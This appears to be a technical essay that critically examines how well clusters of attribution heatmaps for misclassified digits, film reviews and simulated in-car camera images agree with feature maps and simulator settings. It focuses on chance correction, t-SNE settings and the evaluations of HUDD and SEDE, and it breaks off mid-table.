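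*V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) introduced homogeneity and completeness for comparing clusters with known classes. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains inputs from few classes, and completeness is high when the inputs of each class fall in few clusters. Homogeneity is the mutual information between clusters and classes divided by the entropy of the classes, and completeness is the same mutual information divided by the entropy of the clusters. The V-measure is their harmonic mean. If the feature-map cells are treated as the classes, homogeneity measures much the same thing as Gini similarity computed on the heatmap clusters, and completeness corresponds to the opposite direction. Zohdinasab and colleagues keep only the better direction, whereas the V-measure is low if either score is low.

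The table compares the measures on the eight inputs and on three clusterings of 250 digits. A feature map divides these digits into five cells of 50. For the eight inputs, A takes the place of the cells.

| Grouping | Gini similarity | Adjusted Rand index | Adjusted mutual information | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-input example | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
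| 50 clusters of five, ten inside each cell | 1 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 250 clusters of one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| A single cluster of 250 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 50 neat clusters show why the adjusted Rand index is a poor substitute for Gini similarity. None of them crosses a cell boundary, which is unlikely in a random grouping, but they get a lower adjusted Rand index than the eight-input example because they separate most of the pairs that the cells put together. The index is suitable for checking whether two techniques would give an engineer nearly the same groups, but it is too strict when finer groups are acceptable as long as they are pure.

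Homogeneity fits that second purpose better, but it doesn't correct for chance, so clusters of one input still get a perfect score. Adjusted mutual information can meet both requirements if we use the smaller of the two entropies as the maximum mutual information. It then equals 0.25 for the eight-input example and 1 for the 50 neat clusters, which determine every digit's cell exactly. When every digit has its own cluster, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which at least shows that the comparison is uninformative.

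The choice also depends on the sizes of the cells. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend the adjusted Rand index when the reference grouping has large clusters of equal size, and adjusted mutual information when it is unbalanced and includes small ones. The lopsided map above is clearly the second kind. Its cell of 230 digits accounts for 99.8% of all pairs that share a cell, so the adjusted Rand index would be nearly the same whether or not the heatmaps had isolated the 20 digits in the other four cells. Those 20 may be the ones with the unusual defect the engineer is looking for.

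### Choosing what counts as random

Every correction for chance assumes some way of generating random groupings. Hubert and Arabie use the permutation model, which shuffles inputs among clusters of fixed sizes. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) compares this model with one that fixes only the number of clusters and one that allows every possible grouping. The paper also distinguishes two-sided comparisons, in which both groupings are random, from one-sided comparisons, which hold a reference grouping fixed.

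The choice of random model can reverse a conclusion. Gates and Ahn applied a standard clustering algorithm to 35 sets of gene measurements from cancerous and healthy tissue and compared the clusters with the known tissue types. In seven sets, the adjusted Rand index was better than chance under the permutation model but worse than chance under a one-sided model with a fixed number of clusters. In three others, the reverse was true. They also ran k-means, an algorithm that produces a preset number of clusters, 400 times on 1,797 handwritten digits. The cluster sizes varied widely between runs, and changing the random model changed the rank of most runs.

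When a feature map has lopsided cells, the expected Rand index can differ greatly between the two models of chance. For the 44 roughly equal heatmap clusters and the cells of 230, 8, 6, 4 and 2 digits, the expected index is 0.79 if both groupings are random and only the numbers of clusters are fixed, because nearly all random groupings into five clusters have clusters of similar size. Under the permutation model, which keeps the lopsided cells, it is 0.17. An observed index of 0.5 would therefore be far below chance under the first model but far above it under the permutation model.

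Gates and Ahn advise choosing the random model based on what the clustering method holds fixed and whether one grouping serves as a reference. The feature map is a natural reference because its cells follow from the feature values and are the same in every run. Keeping it fixed and randomising only the 44 heatmap clusters also gives an expected Rand index of 0.17. Affinity propagation is harder to model because it fixes neither the number of clusters nor their sizes. For a method like this, Gates and Ahn suggest basing the random model on the numbers of clusters it produces.

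Shuffling seems a reasonable default. The chance formula for Gini similarity already assumes it, and it removes the part of a score that comes from cluster sizes alone. A researcher could shuffle the heatmap cluster labels among the 250 inputs a few thousand times and compute the larger of the two Gini similarities each time. This would also correct for the increase in the score that comes from reporting the better direction, which the formula leaves out.

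A shuffled grouping is still a weak baseline. Heatmap clusters that reflect only the digit's shape could score higher than it, because shape also affects luminosity and orientation. Heatmap clusters from an untrained copy of the network would be a stronger baseline, but the 2023 comparison did not include this control.

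## A direct comparison on misread digits and film reviews

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared seven feature maps with six clusterings of heatmaps, first on 250 misclassified digits and then on 250 misclassified film reviews. The average Gini similarity was 0.65 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for LIME, and they concluded that low-level and high-level explanations partition the inputs differently. This is clearly true in the strict sense, because identical groupings would score 1, but the size of the difference is much less clear. The scores depend on group sizes that the paper doesn't report, and the paper doesn't compare the two heatmap methods with each other.

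### The misclassified inputs

Every digit in the sample is a 5 that the network took for another digit. The network is so accurate that only 11 of them came from the test set. The other 239 came from two test generators. DeepJanus, which alters an explicit model of the digit's shape, produced 35, and Sinvad, which uses a generative neural network, produced 204. Riccio and Tonella found earlier that these two generators had the highest share of images that still show the intended digit. That share is below 100%, so the sample may include a few images that a person wouldn't call a 5 either, and in those cases there is no error to explain.

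The reviews are all positive ones that a second network misclassified as negative. This network classifies 88.0% of its test set correctly, which left plenty of real errors to use. The researchers pooled 1,924 misclassified test reviews with 663 generated by DeepHyperion and drew 250 at random, so about 186 of the 250 should be real reviews.

Sinvad made four out of every five digits, so the sample is a weak basis for conclusions about handwriting. The mixture could also distort the agreement scores. If Sinvad's strokes were fainter than DeepJanus's, for example, grouping the digits by luminosity or by heatmap would tend to separate the two generators, and the groupings would agree for a reason unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. The paper doesn't break the scores down by source. The average similarity is higher for the reviews (0.69) than for the digits (0.60), but the two tasks use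 different features and probably have different cell sizes, so this doesn't show that the explanations agree better on real failures.

### From heatmaps to clusters

For Integrated Gradients, the researchers approximated the integral with 50 steps. For LIME, they made 100 altered copies of each digit and 5,000 of each review. They then clustered the heatmaps in three forms. Raw heatmaps keep all their hundreds or thousands of attributions. Global projections compress the heatmaps to two dimensions using inputs from all classes, and local projections do the same using only inputs from one class. The researchers used projections because distances between sparse heatmaps in so many dimensions tend towards extreme values, which can lead to degenerate clusters.

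The projection algorithm, t-SNE, places inputs on a plane in such a way that close neighbours stay close. It first converts the distances between heatmaps $x_i$ into weights:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The weight $p_{j|i}$ is large if $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$, and the width $\sigma_i$ determines how many neighbours get substantial weight. Users set the width indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is 2 raised to the entropy of the weights in bits. For example, four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. The algorithm then computes weights in a similar way from distances on the plane and moves the points until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible.

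Zohdinasab and colleagues used a perplexity of 1, whereas users typically choose a value between 5 and 50. A perplexity of 1 means an entropy of zero, so a single neighbour has all the weight. The projection then keeps each heatmap near its closest neighbour but preserves almost nothing else. The heatmaps form small clumps whose relative positions depend largely on the random starting layout, so a cluster of 13 digits on the plane may combine several clumps whose heatmaps have little in common.

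The researchers chose this perplexity because it had the highest silhouette score in preliminary runs. The silhouette score compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It measures whether clusters are compact and well separated, but not whether the plane preserves the distances between heatmaps, so a projection that distorts those distances by pulling nearest neighbours into tight clumps will score well. They acknowledge that their settings could affect the results and present the preliminary runs as a safeguard, but selecting by silhouette score doesn't protect against this distortion.

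To form the clusters, they used affinity propagation, which groups inputs around exemplars, meaning members of the sample that serve as cluster centres. It starts from a similarity $s(i,k)$ for every pair of inputs, here based on Euclidean distance, and repeatedly updates two numbers for each pair:

$$r(i,k) \leftarrow s(i,k) - \max_{k' \neq k} \bigl[ a(i,k') + s(i,k') \bigr]$$

$$a(i,k) \leftarrow \min\Bigl[ 0,\; r(k,k) + \sum_{i' \notin \{i,k\}} \max\bigl(0, r(i',k)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

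The responsibility $r(i,k)$ measures how much better $k$ suits $i$ as an exemplar than the best alternative. The availability $a(i,k)$ measures how much support $k$ has from other inputs, and its formula differs slightly when $i$ and $k$ are the same input. Once these values stop changing, the algorithm assigns each input to the exemplar with the highest sum of the two.

The researchers preferred this algorithm to k-means because it considers every input as a possible centre and doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. The number still depends on the preference, $s(k,k)$, which controls how readily an input becomes an exemplar. Higher preferences produce more clusters. The paper's list of settings doesn't include the preference.

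The researchers built a feature map for every combination of one, two or three features, which gives seven maps per task. They divided each axis into five intervals and treated each non-empty cell as a group. Two attribution methods in three forms each give six heatmap clusterings, so there are 42 comparisons per task. Because LIME and t-SNE both involve randomness, the researchers generated and clustered the heatmaps ten times and averaged the results.

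### The similarity scores

The raw heatmaps formed about twice as many clusters as the projected ones and were more similar to the feature maps. The table shows the average number of clusters and the mean similarity over the seven maps, with the lowest and highest scores in parentheses.

| Heatmaps | Digits: clusters | Digits: similarity | Reviews: clusters | Reviews: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
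| Integrated Gradients, raw | 44.0 | 0.79 (0.70–0.94) | 35.1 | 0.79 (0.74–0.87) |
| Integrated Gradients, global projection | 18.7 | 0.54 (0.40–0.82) | 14.8 | 0.62 (0.52–0.71) |
| Integrated Gradients, local projection | 20.5 | 0.56 (0.41–0.83) | 18.2 | 0.63 (0.53–0.73) |
| LIME, raw | 39.0 | 0.67 (0.55–0.89) | 38.5 | 0.82 (0.77–0.89) |
| LIME, global projection | 17.7 | 0.53 (0.39–0.82) | 17.3 | 0.64 (0.55–0.72) |
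| LIME, local projection | 19.0 | 0.54 (0.40–0.83) | 18.3 | 0.65 (0.56–0.74) |

The highest score for digits, 0.94, is between raw Integrated Gradients heatmaps and the map that records only orientation. For reviews, the highest is 0.89, between raw LIME heatmaps and the number of verbs. The lowest scores come from comparing projected heatmaps with two-feature maps. They are 0.39 for digits, with LIME and the features moves and luminosity, and 0.52 for reviews, with Integrated Gradients and the features positive and negative words.

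The headline averages of 0.65 and 0.64 weight the projected heatmaps twice as heavily as the raw ones because there are two kinds of projection. The raw heatmaps alone average 0.77 and the projected ones 0.59, so an engineer who clustered heatmaps without t-SNE would see noticeably higher scores than the headline averages.

Zohdinasab and colleagues call the averages relatively low. They compare them to a cluster of 100 inputs with 23 strays, which is accurate if all the strays come from the same other group, since $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$. If each came from a different group, the score would be 0.60. The comparison also suggests large clusters that are mostly right, but the actual clusters were much smaller, averaging about six digits for the raw clusters and 13 for the projected ones. An average of 0.65 could also come from a very uneven mixture. If half the clusters contained a single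 input each, and so scored 1, the other half would average 0.30.

No combination meets the researchers' criterion of pure clusters and nearly equal numbers of groups. The two-feature maps have about as many cells as the projected heatmaps have clusters, but the similarity between the two groupings is low. The one-feature maps match the raw heatmaps well, but have five cells, while the raw heatmaps have 35 to 44 clusters.

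The fairest comparison is probably between the raw heatmaps and the three-feature maps, which have 31 non-empty cells for the digits and 27 for the reviews. These numbers are reasonably close to the raw cluster counts, and the comparison doesn't use t-SNE. For digits, the similarity is 0.70 with Integrated Gradients and 0.55 with LIME. For reviews, it is 0.74 with Integrated Gradients and 0.81 with LIME. The groupings differ in all four cases, but the LIME scores differ by 0.26 between the two tasks, so a single average would hide much of the variation.

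### How group sizes affect the scores

The paper doesn't report a chance level, but the cluster counts show part of its effect. With five cells, the chance level is at least 0.34 for 44 clusters and at least 0.26 for 19. If all groups are about equal in size, the difference in counts alone gives raw heatmaps an advantage of about 0.08. The actual gap is often larger. On the map of moves, for example, raw Integrated Gradients heatmaps score 0.83 and globally projected ones score 0.49.

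Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that raw heatmaps retain more information about the features. This is plausible, especially since a perplexity of 1 discards so much of it. But the raw heatmaps may also have had more clusters with only one or two inputs, which would raise their scores further. The researchers introduced the projections because they feared degenerate clusters, and if they were right, the high raw scores are unreliable.

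Heatmap clusters can be uneven. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) applies SpRAy, an earlier method for clustering heatmaps, with the number of clusters set to four. Two of the clusters were large, and the other two contained only 14 and 4 images.

The published scores are also indirect evidence that the feature maps contain very small cells. The next table gives the digit scores for each map, using the global projection for the projected heatmaps.

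| Features in the map | Non-empty cells | Integrated Gradients, raw | Integrated Gradients, projected | LIME, raw | LIME, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 5 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Luminosity | 5 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Orientation | 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Moves and luminosity | 17 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Luminosity and orientation | 15 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
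| Moves and orientation | 14 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| All three | 31 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

With projected Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the map of moves and luminosity scores 0.40, and adding orientation raises the score to 0.55. Adding an axis splits existing cells, and this can never make a heatmap cluster purer, because digits that shared a cell before may now be in different ones. The increase must therefore come from the opposite direction of the comparison, which measures how pure the cells are when labelled by heatmap cluster. (The reported score is always the higher of the two directions.)

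In that direction, a cell with one digit is perfectly pure whatever its heatmap looks like. Adding orientation increases the number of non-empty cells from 17 to 31, and many of the new cells may contain very few digits. If 15 of the 31 cells had one digit each and the others shared the rest equally, random heatmap clusters would score about 0.54, almost exactly the observed value. The small cells could instead contain two or three digits whose heatmaps are alike. The scores are consistent with either explanation. Similarly, adding the number of verbs to the reviews' map of positive and negative words raises the score from 0.52 to 0.68.

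Zohdinasab describes this problem in another chapter of her thesis, which tests automatically extracted features. She notes that cells with a single input artificially lower the average impurity, and finds that they make up about 40% of the relevant maps. The chapter on heatmaps reprints the 2023 tables without a similar check and doesn't give the cell sizes.

Orientation scores at least 0.82 with all six heatmap clusterings. There is good reason to expect some real agreement, because tilting a digit moves its strokes to different pixels and so changes the heatmap. But uneven cell sizes could also produce these scores. If about 90% of the digits fell into a single one of the five orientation intervals, random clusters would score about 0.83 against the map, and the projected heatmaps scored 0.82 or 0.83. The raw heatmaps' score of 0.94 would still be above chance if their 44 clusters were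 similar in size, because random clusters would then score 0.85. But if 30 of the 44 contained only one digit each, random clusters would also score 0.94.

Relative to chance, the lowest scores may reflect more agreement than the high ones. If the 17 cells of the moves and luminosity map were equally full, random clusters would score only about 0.13 with projected heatmaps, so the observed 0.40 would be well above chance. It is therefore risky to conclude from this table that heatmaps capture orientation better than they capture stroke thickness or gaps.

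The paper's significance tests don't resolve any of this. Zohdinasab and colleagues used them to compare raw with projected heatmaps over the ten runs, and almost always found a significant difference with a large effect, but none of the tests compares a score with chance. The runs also all use the same 250 inputs, and Integrated Gradients is deterministic, so the tests show that the difference would persist if someone repeated the analysis on these inputs, but not that it would persist for a new sample of failures.

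### How well heatmap methods agree with each other

The meaning of a 0.65 similarity between heatmaps and feature maps depends on how similar the groups produced by Integrated Gradients and LIME are to each other. If that similarity were also 0.65, the gap between low-level and high-level explanations would be no larger than the gap between two low-level methods. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports this comparison. Comparing two separate runs of LIME would also help, since it would show how much the method's results vary from run to run.

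*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an indirect answer. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 have often found that the methods disagree. Twenty-four said that attribution values from different methods are not directly comparable. Instead, they compare which elements rank highest, in what order and with what sign.

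Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks "dull", "plot" and "great" as the three most important words in a review, and another ranks "dull", "great" and "slow". They share two of the three words, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only "dull" has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement counts shared words that push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement also requires the same position. The last two measures compare whole rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation and the share of element pairs that both methods put in the same order.

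They applied these measures to six attribution methods on records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, the methods disagreed severely, with rank agreement over the top 11 words below 0.1 for most pairs. Integrated Gradients and LIME, the two methods in the 2023 comparison, had a clearly lower rank correlation with each other than Integrated Gradients had with the other gradient-based methods.

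On the photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both alter patches of the image and fit a linear model, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same patches, called super-pixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when both scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may vary greatly with how finely the image is divided. In the 2023 digit experiment, Integrated Gradients scored pixels and LIME scored patches, so we should expect their heatmaps to differ considerably.

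These correlations can't be converted into Gini similarities, though. Rank correlation compares two heatmaps of the same input, whereas clustering depends on the distances between heatmaps of different inputs. Low correlation makes different clusters likely but doesn't guarantee them. For example, if a method moved every attribution one pixel to the right without pushing any off the edge, its heatmaps would correlate poorly with the originals, but the distances between heatmaps of different inputs would stay the same, and so would the clusters.

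According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), such disagreement comes mainly from differences in how methods measure an effect, and less from differences in quality. This fits one of Krishna and colleagues' findings on the defendant records. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, and the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Only the methods in the first pair multiply by the input.

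*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the stricter claim that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same output function, baseline, path and way of altering the input. Otherwise, it would be strange if they agreed. A heatmap and a count of negative words have even less in common than two heatmaps, so on this view we should expect low similarity between their groupings.

A single method can give different explanations when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, reviews evidence that the choice of baseline can strongly shape an explanation and that a black baseline may represent absence poorly. It also warns that methods can agree closely and all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks specifically to make attribution methods agree more. Because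 training can increase agreement in this way, agreement does not independently confirm a cause.

The choice of network matters too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with identical predictions can still receive different attributions, for instance when one is tree-based and the other is linear. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reviews work on chest X-rays in which heatmaps were more useful for one network architecture than for another. The 2023 comparison used one trained network per task. A second network that misread the same 250 digits could produce different heatmap clusters and so a different similarity score.

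Euclidean distance seems a reasonable choice for comparing heatmaps. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) ranked pairs of attribution methods by how much they disagree, for many models of the same data. The rankings were notably more stable with Euclidean distance than with measures based on the top elements. The pair that disagreed most varied by task and measure, so the gap between Integrated Gradients and LIME on news articles may not carry over to film reviews.

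*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a study of gene data, does use a score that corrects for chance, although it groups models instead of inputs. It clusters a population of models by their attributions and again by their predicted probabilities. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings was 0.011 with LIME and 0.014 with SHAP. In 97 of 100 splits of the data, clustering by probabilities returned a single cluster, and the index is zero whenever one grouping is a single cluster. The low scores therefore show that the predictions had no clear clusters to match, not that two sets of clusters conflicted. Even a score that corrects for chance needs to be reported with the group sizes.

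### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 grouping experiment, and later work that cites it has other aims. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compares ways of producing test inputs. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *SAFE*, present a tool that analyses a network's failures and retrains it. Riccio also co-authored *XMutant*, which uses attributions to decide which parts of an input to alter when searching for failures, but doesn't compare them with interpretable features.

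*Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, by Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, is the closest thing to an extension, but it covers only the high-level features. It replaces expert-defined features with automatically extracted ones. In principle, this could reduce the dependence on three hand-picked axes, which the 2023 paper lists as a threat to its validity.

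*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between attribution methods to how they treat interactions between features and how they treat correlated features. It divides the feature space into regions where these effects are small, so the methods agree better within each region. This could help an engineer find inputs for which the choice of attribution method matters less, but it chooses the regions to reduce disagreement, not to group failures together.

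Zohdinasab and colleagues planned a larger evaluation with more explanation techniques, clustering methods and tasks, but several gaps in the 2023 results could be filled with just the original 500 inputs. They have published their code and data as unboxer, so someone could count the inputs in each cell, calculate the chance level, and compare the Integrated Gradients clusters directly with the LIME clusters.

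## Checking heatmap groups against known image properties

Nobody knew the real causes of the errors on digits and reviews, so that comparison couldn't check either grouping against them. Simulated images allow a more direct check because a simulator draws each image from numerical settings, such as the angle of a head or the brightness of a lamp. Researchers can look up whether images with similar heatmaps also have similar settings. When Fahmy and colleagues did this for HUDD, most of its clusters covered a narrow range of at least one setting. For gaze and head pose, this result is far above chance. But grouping the errors by their correct labels would probably have done about as well, so the result is weaker evidence about causes than it seems.

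### How HUDD forms its groups

HUDD starts by running LRP on each test image that a network gets wrong. It keeps the relevance scores at every layer, so each image has one heatmap per layer. Five of the six networks in the study follow the design of AlexNet, an image classifier whose eighth-layer heatmap has 169 × 256 = 43,264 entries and whose tenth-layer heatmap has 4,096.

HUDD clusters the images separately for each layer. It first rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1:

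$$\tilde{H}_{ij} = \frac{H_{ij} - \min_L}{\max_L - \min_L}$$

Here $\min_L$ and $\max_L$ are the smallest and largest scores across all heatmaps of layer $L$. Rescaling makes the layers comparable. It multiplies all distances within a layer by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which images are close together.

The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their rescaled heatmaps. Each image begins in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters. It follows Ward's rule, choosing the pair whose merger adds the least to the total squared distance between heatmaps and their cluster averages. If two clusters contain $a$ and $b$ images and their average heatmaps are a distance $d$ apart, merging them adds $\frac{ab}{a+b}d^2$ to this total.

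To decide how many clusters to keep, HUDD measures how spread out they are. For a layer with $K$ clusters and $N$ images, it calculates

$$W = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{|C_j|}{N}\, D_j$$

where $D_j$ is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster $C_j$. It then looks for the number of clusters beyond which $W$ barely decreases. After doing this for every layer, HUDD keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest $W$, which Fahmy and colleagues regard as the most cohesive.

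This formula favours layers with many clusters, which is questionable. The weights $|C_j|/N$ already add up to 1, so the sum is an average distance, which the formula then divides by $K$. For example, a layer with 20 clusters and an average distance of 8 ($W = 0.4$) would be chosen over one with 10 clusters and an average distance of 5 ($W = 0.5$), although the first layer's images are less alike. Layer size also affects $W$, because Euclidean distances tend to grow with the number of entries. But the choice of layer doesn't use the simulator settings, so it can't have been tuned to match them.

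The winning heatmap may therefore cover inner neurons instead of pixels. Fahmy and colleagues intended this because inner layers can ignore irrelevant details such as the background. Heatmaps of inner layers may also depend less on position than pixel heatmaps. So good results for HUDD don't show that clusters of pixel heatmaps, like those in the 2023 comparison, would match the settings equally well.

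### Clusters and simulator settings

Fahmy and colleagues checked the clusters of four networks for in-car cameras. One classifies a driver's gaze direction, one detects drowsiness by deciding whether an eye is open, and one classifies head pose. The fourth locates 27 facial landmarks, such as points on the eyelids and lips. An image counts as an error for this network if the landmarks are off by more than four pixels on average, and HUDD clustered these errors separately for seven parts of the face.

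For each setting $p$ and cluster $C$, they calculated the variance reduction:

$$R_p(C) = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ in } C}{\text{variance of } p \text{ among all errors}}$$

If head angle has a variance of 300 among all errors but only 60 within a cluster, the reduction is 0.8. A cluster passed the test if the reduction was at least 0.5 for at least one setting. The settings included measurements derived from the simulator's output, such as the distance between the pupil and the lower eyelid.

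In a second, stricter test, the researchers checked whether the shared setting was a plausible cause of failure. They listed unsafe values, where they expected the network to fail, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes or a head turned as far as it will go. A cluster passed if one of these settings had a variance reduction of at least 0.5 and an average close to an unsafe value. They left out the landmark network because they couldn't say in advance which values would be unsafe.

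| Network | Errors | Clusters | Settings | Passed the variance test | Near an unsafe value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 5,371 | 16 | 13 | 100% | 13 of 15 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 18 | 100% | 15 of 17 |
| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 54 | 96% | not tested |
| Drowsiness | 506 | 14 | 13 | 57% | 8 of 14 |

(The paper lists 16 gaze clusters but uses 15 in the second test.)

Some of the gaze clusters are easy to interpret. Two contain eyes whose pupils are barely visible, and two others contain eyes whose gaze direction is almost exactly on the border between two classes. Another contains eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the network has no class for. An engineer who looked at five images from each gaze cluster would see 80 images instead of 5,371.

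Both tests check only whether the images in a cluster are alike, which is roughly what is called homogeneity. They don't check completeness, which is whether all errors with the same cause end up in the same cluster. The two clusters of barely visible pupils suggest that such errors are sometimes split up.

The second test is also less strict than it sounds. For settings such as gaze and head angle, an average counts as close if its distance from an unsafe value is within 25% of the interval between that value and the next. This applies at both ends, so half of every interval qualifies. If each head-pose cluster had a narrow range of both listed angles, and its averages could fall anywhere between the unsafe values, three-quarters of the clusters would pass by chance. That is about 13 of the 17, compared with the 15 that did pass.

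The second test is also of little use for identifying whole-image causes, because the researchers listed no unsafe values for the several lighting properties that the simulators recorded. A cluster of badly lit faces could pass the variance test, but it could pass the second test only if the faces also shared something like a head angle. The prediction that heatmaps group local defects better than they group poor lighting is therefore untested here.

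### Clusters that matched no setting

Ten clusters failed the second test, and Fahmy and colleagues looked through them for other common features. In two of the head-pose clusters, the faces had visible white teeth. The training images showed no teeth, and white teeth stand out in greyscale, so they may well have confused the network. The six unmatched drowsiness clusters contained thin, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator has no setting for, or pupils partly covered by the eyelid. One gaze cluster also had partly covered pupils. The other gaze cluster contained abnormally open eyes, and its variance reduction for the relevant setting was 44%, just short of the threshold.

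If these interpretations are right, heatmaps can reveal causes that people can name but didn't think to measure. A feature map would probably miss those causes.

However, the researchers found these features by looking at clusters they already expected to have something in common. People are good at finding a shared feature in almost any small set of faces. A fairer test would be to compare how often teeth are visible in these two clusters and in the other head-pose errors, or to close the mouths in the simulator and see whether the network then classifies the images correctly.

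### How random groups would score

Fahmy and colleagues didn't compare the clusters with random groups, but a rough estimate is possible. If a setting is normally distributed, the variance in a random group of $n$ images, divided by the variance among all errors, behaves like a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom divided by $n-1$. This gives the probability that one setting's variance is halved by luck. With $m$ independent settings, the probability that at least one passes is

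$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

where $q$ is the probability for a single setting.

The landmark clusters have about 22 images on average, so $q$ is about 0.029. If the 54 coordinates were independent, a random group would pass about 80% of the time. The true figure is lower because the coordinates are correlated. For example, all the points on an eye move together when a head turns. If the 54 coordinates behaved like 10 independent ones, about 25% of random groups would pass. The observed 96% is probably above chance, but it is much less impressive than it appears.

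A stricter threshold gives clearer evidence. The share of clusters with a variance reduction of at least 90% was 29% for drowsiness, 93% for gaze and 69% on average. Since these two networks had the lowest and highest shares, the landmark share must have been above 60%. A random group of 22 images would almost never reach the 90% threshold, even with 54 independent coordinates. Only very small groups, of about five images, would often reach it.

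For drowsiness, the clusters average 36 images and there are 13 settings, so fewer than 10% of random groups would pass the original 50% test. About one of the 14 clusters should pass by luck, but 8 passed. Uneven cluster sizes could narrow this gap, because a random group of only ten images would pass about 80% of the time. The gaze and head-pose clusters are much larger, averaging over 300 and 90 images respectively, and random groups of these sizes would practically never pass.

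Random groups are an easy baseline to beat, though, and grouping the errors by their correct labels would be a harder one. The gaze network has eight classes, each covering 45 degrees. If the errors were spread evenly around the circle, their gaze angles would have a variance of 10,800. Within any class that doesn't straddle zero degrees, the variance would be at most about 506, a reduction of at least 95%. Grouping by label would also more than halve the variance of head angles if the errors were spread evenly over the range.

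Heatmap clusters might partly follow the labels, because LRP starts from the score of a particular class. They don't just reproduce the network's outputs, since the cluster of eyes looking straight ahead includes images with different wrong answers. But the evaluation doesn't show how much the heatmaps add to what an engineer could learn by sorting the errors by label.

Landmark coordinates record where the parts of the face are. Heatmaps that keep positional information tend to be similar when the faces are in similar places, so clustering them could produce a high variance reduction for these coordinates whether or not position caused the errors.

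Retraining tests causes more directly, since removing a root cause should reduce the errors. Fahmy and colleagues used the clusters to select new images, retrained each network on them and compared the results with two baselines that didn't use the clusters. The head-pose network's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 68.1%, but the better baseline reached 66.7% with the same number of newly labelled images. On all six networks, HUDD beat the better baseline by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The clusters seem to help, but most of the improvement comes from adding more data.

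### Turning clusters into rules

With HUDD, an engineer still has to work out by eye what the images in each cluster have in common. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) automates this step with a tool called SEDE, which translates the low-level explanation in a heatmap cluster into a high-level one, a logical expression such as "the head is turned by more than 50 degrees".

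SEDE is designed for real photographs, which have no simulator settings to look up. It first uses HUDD to cluster the photographs that a network gets wrong. For each cluster, it then uses a simulator to make similar images, in three searches:

1. It looks for a varied set of images that belong to the cluster. An image belongs if its heatmap is no further from that of the cluster's most central photograph than the heatmap of the cluster's outermost photograph is.
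2. For each of these images, it looks for a similar one that also belongs to the cluster and that the network gets wrong.
3. For each of the failing images, it looks for a similar one that the network gets right.

The variety in the first search is meant to prevent false patterns. Without it, the researchers note, a search could get stuck on people with blue eyes whose heads are turned by 45 degrees, although eye colour has no effect on the output. The three searches took about 80 hours per cluster with a simple simulator and 400 with a more detailed one.

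A rule-learning algorithm then compares the settings of the failing and passing images. In one example, it predicts an error when the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, or when it is turned more than 30 degrees and tilted more than 60. Because the passing images closely resemble the failing ones, the algorithm leaves out any property that both sets share, such as a face looking upwards. SEDE therefore adds the range that each remaining setting takes among the failing images. This keeps shared conditions that matter, but it can also add conditions unrelated to the failure.

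The researchers tested SEDE on a landmark network and two head-pose networks, which had 31 clusters between them. They dropped five clusters for which the simulator couldn't produce suitable images. In one of these, the network's errors may have been due to jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. For each of the other 26 clusters, they generated 500 images that matched its expression and measured how often the network got them wrong. The averages in the table give each cluster equal weight.

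| Network | Errors on random simulated images | Errors on matching images, average | Lowest and highest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 13.0% | 50.0% | 20.2% and 93.8% |
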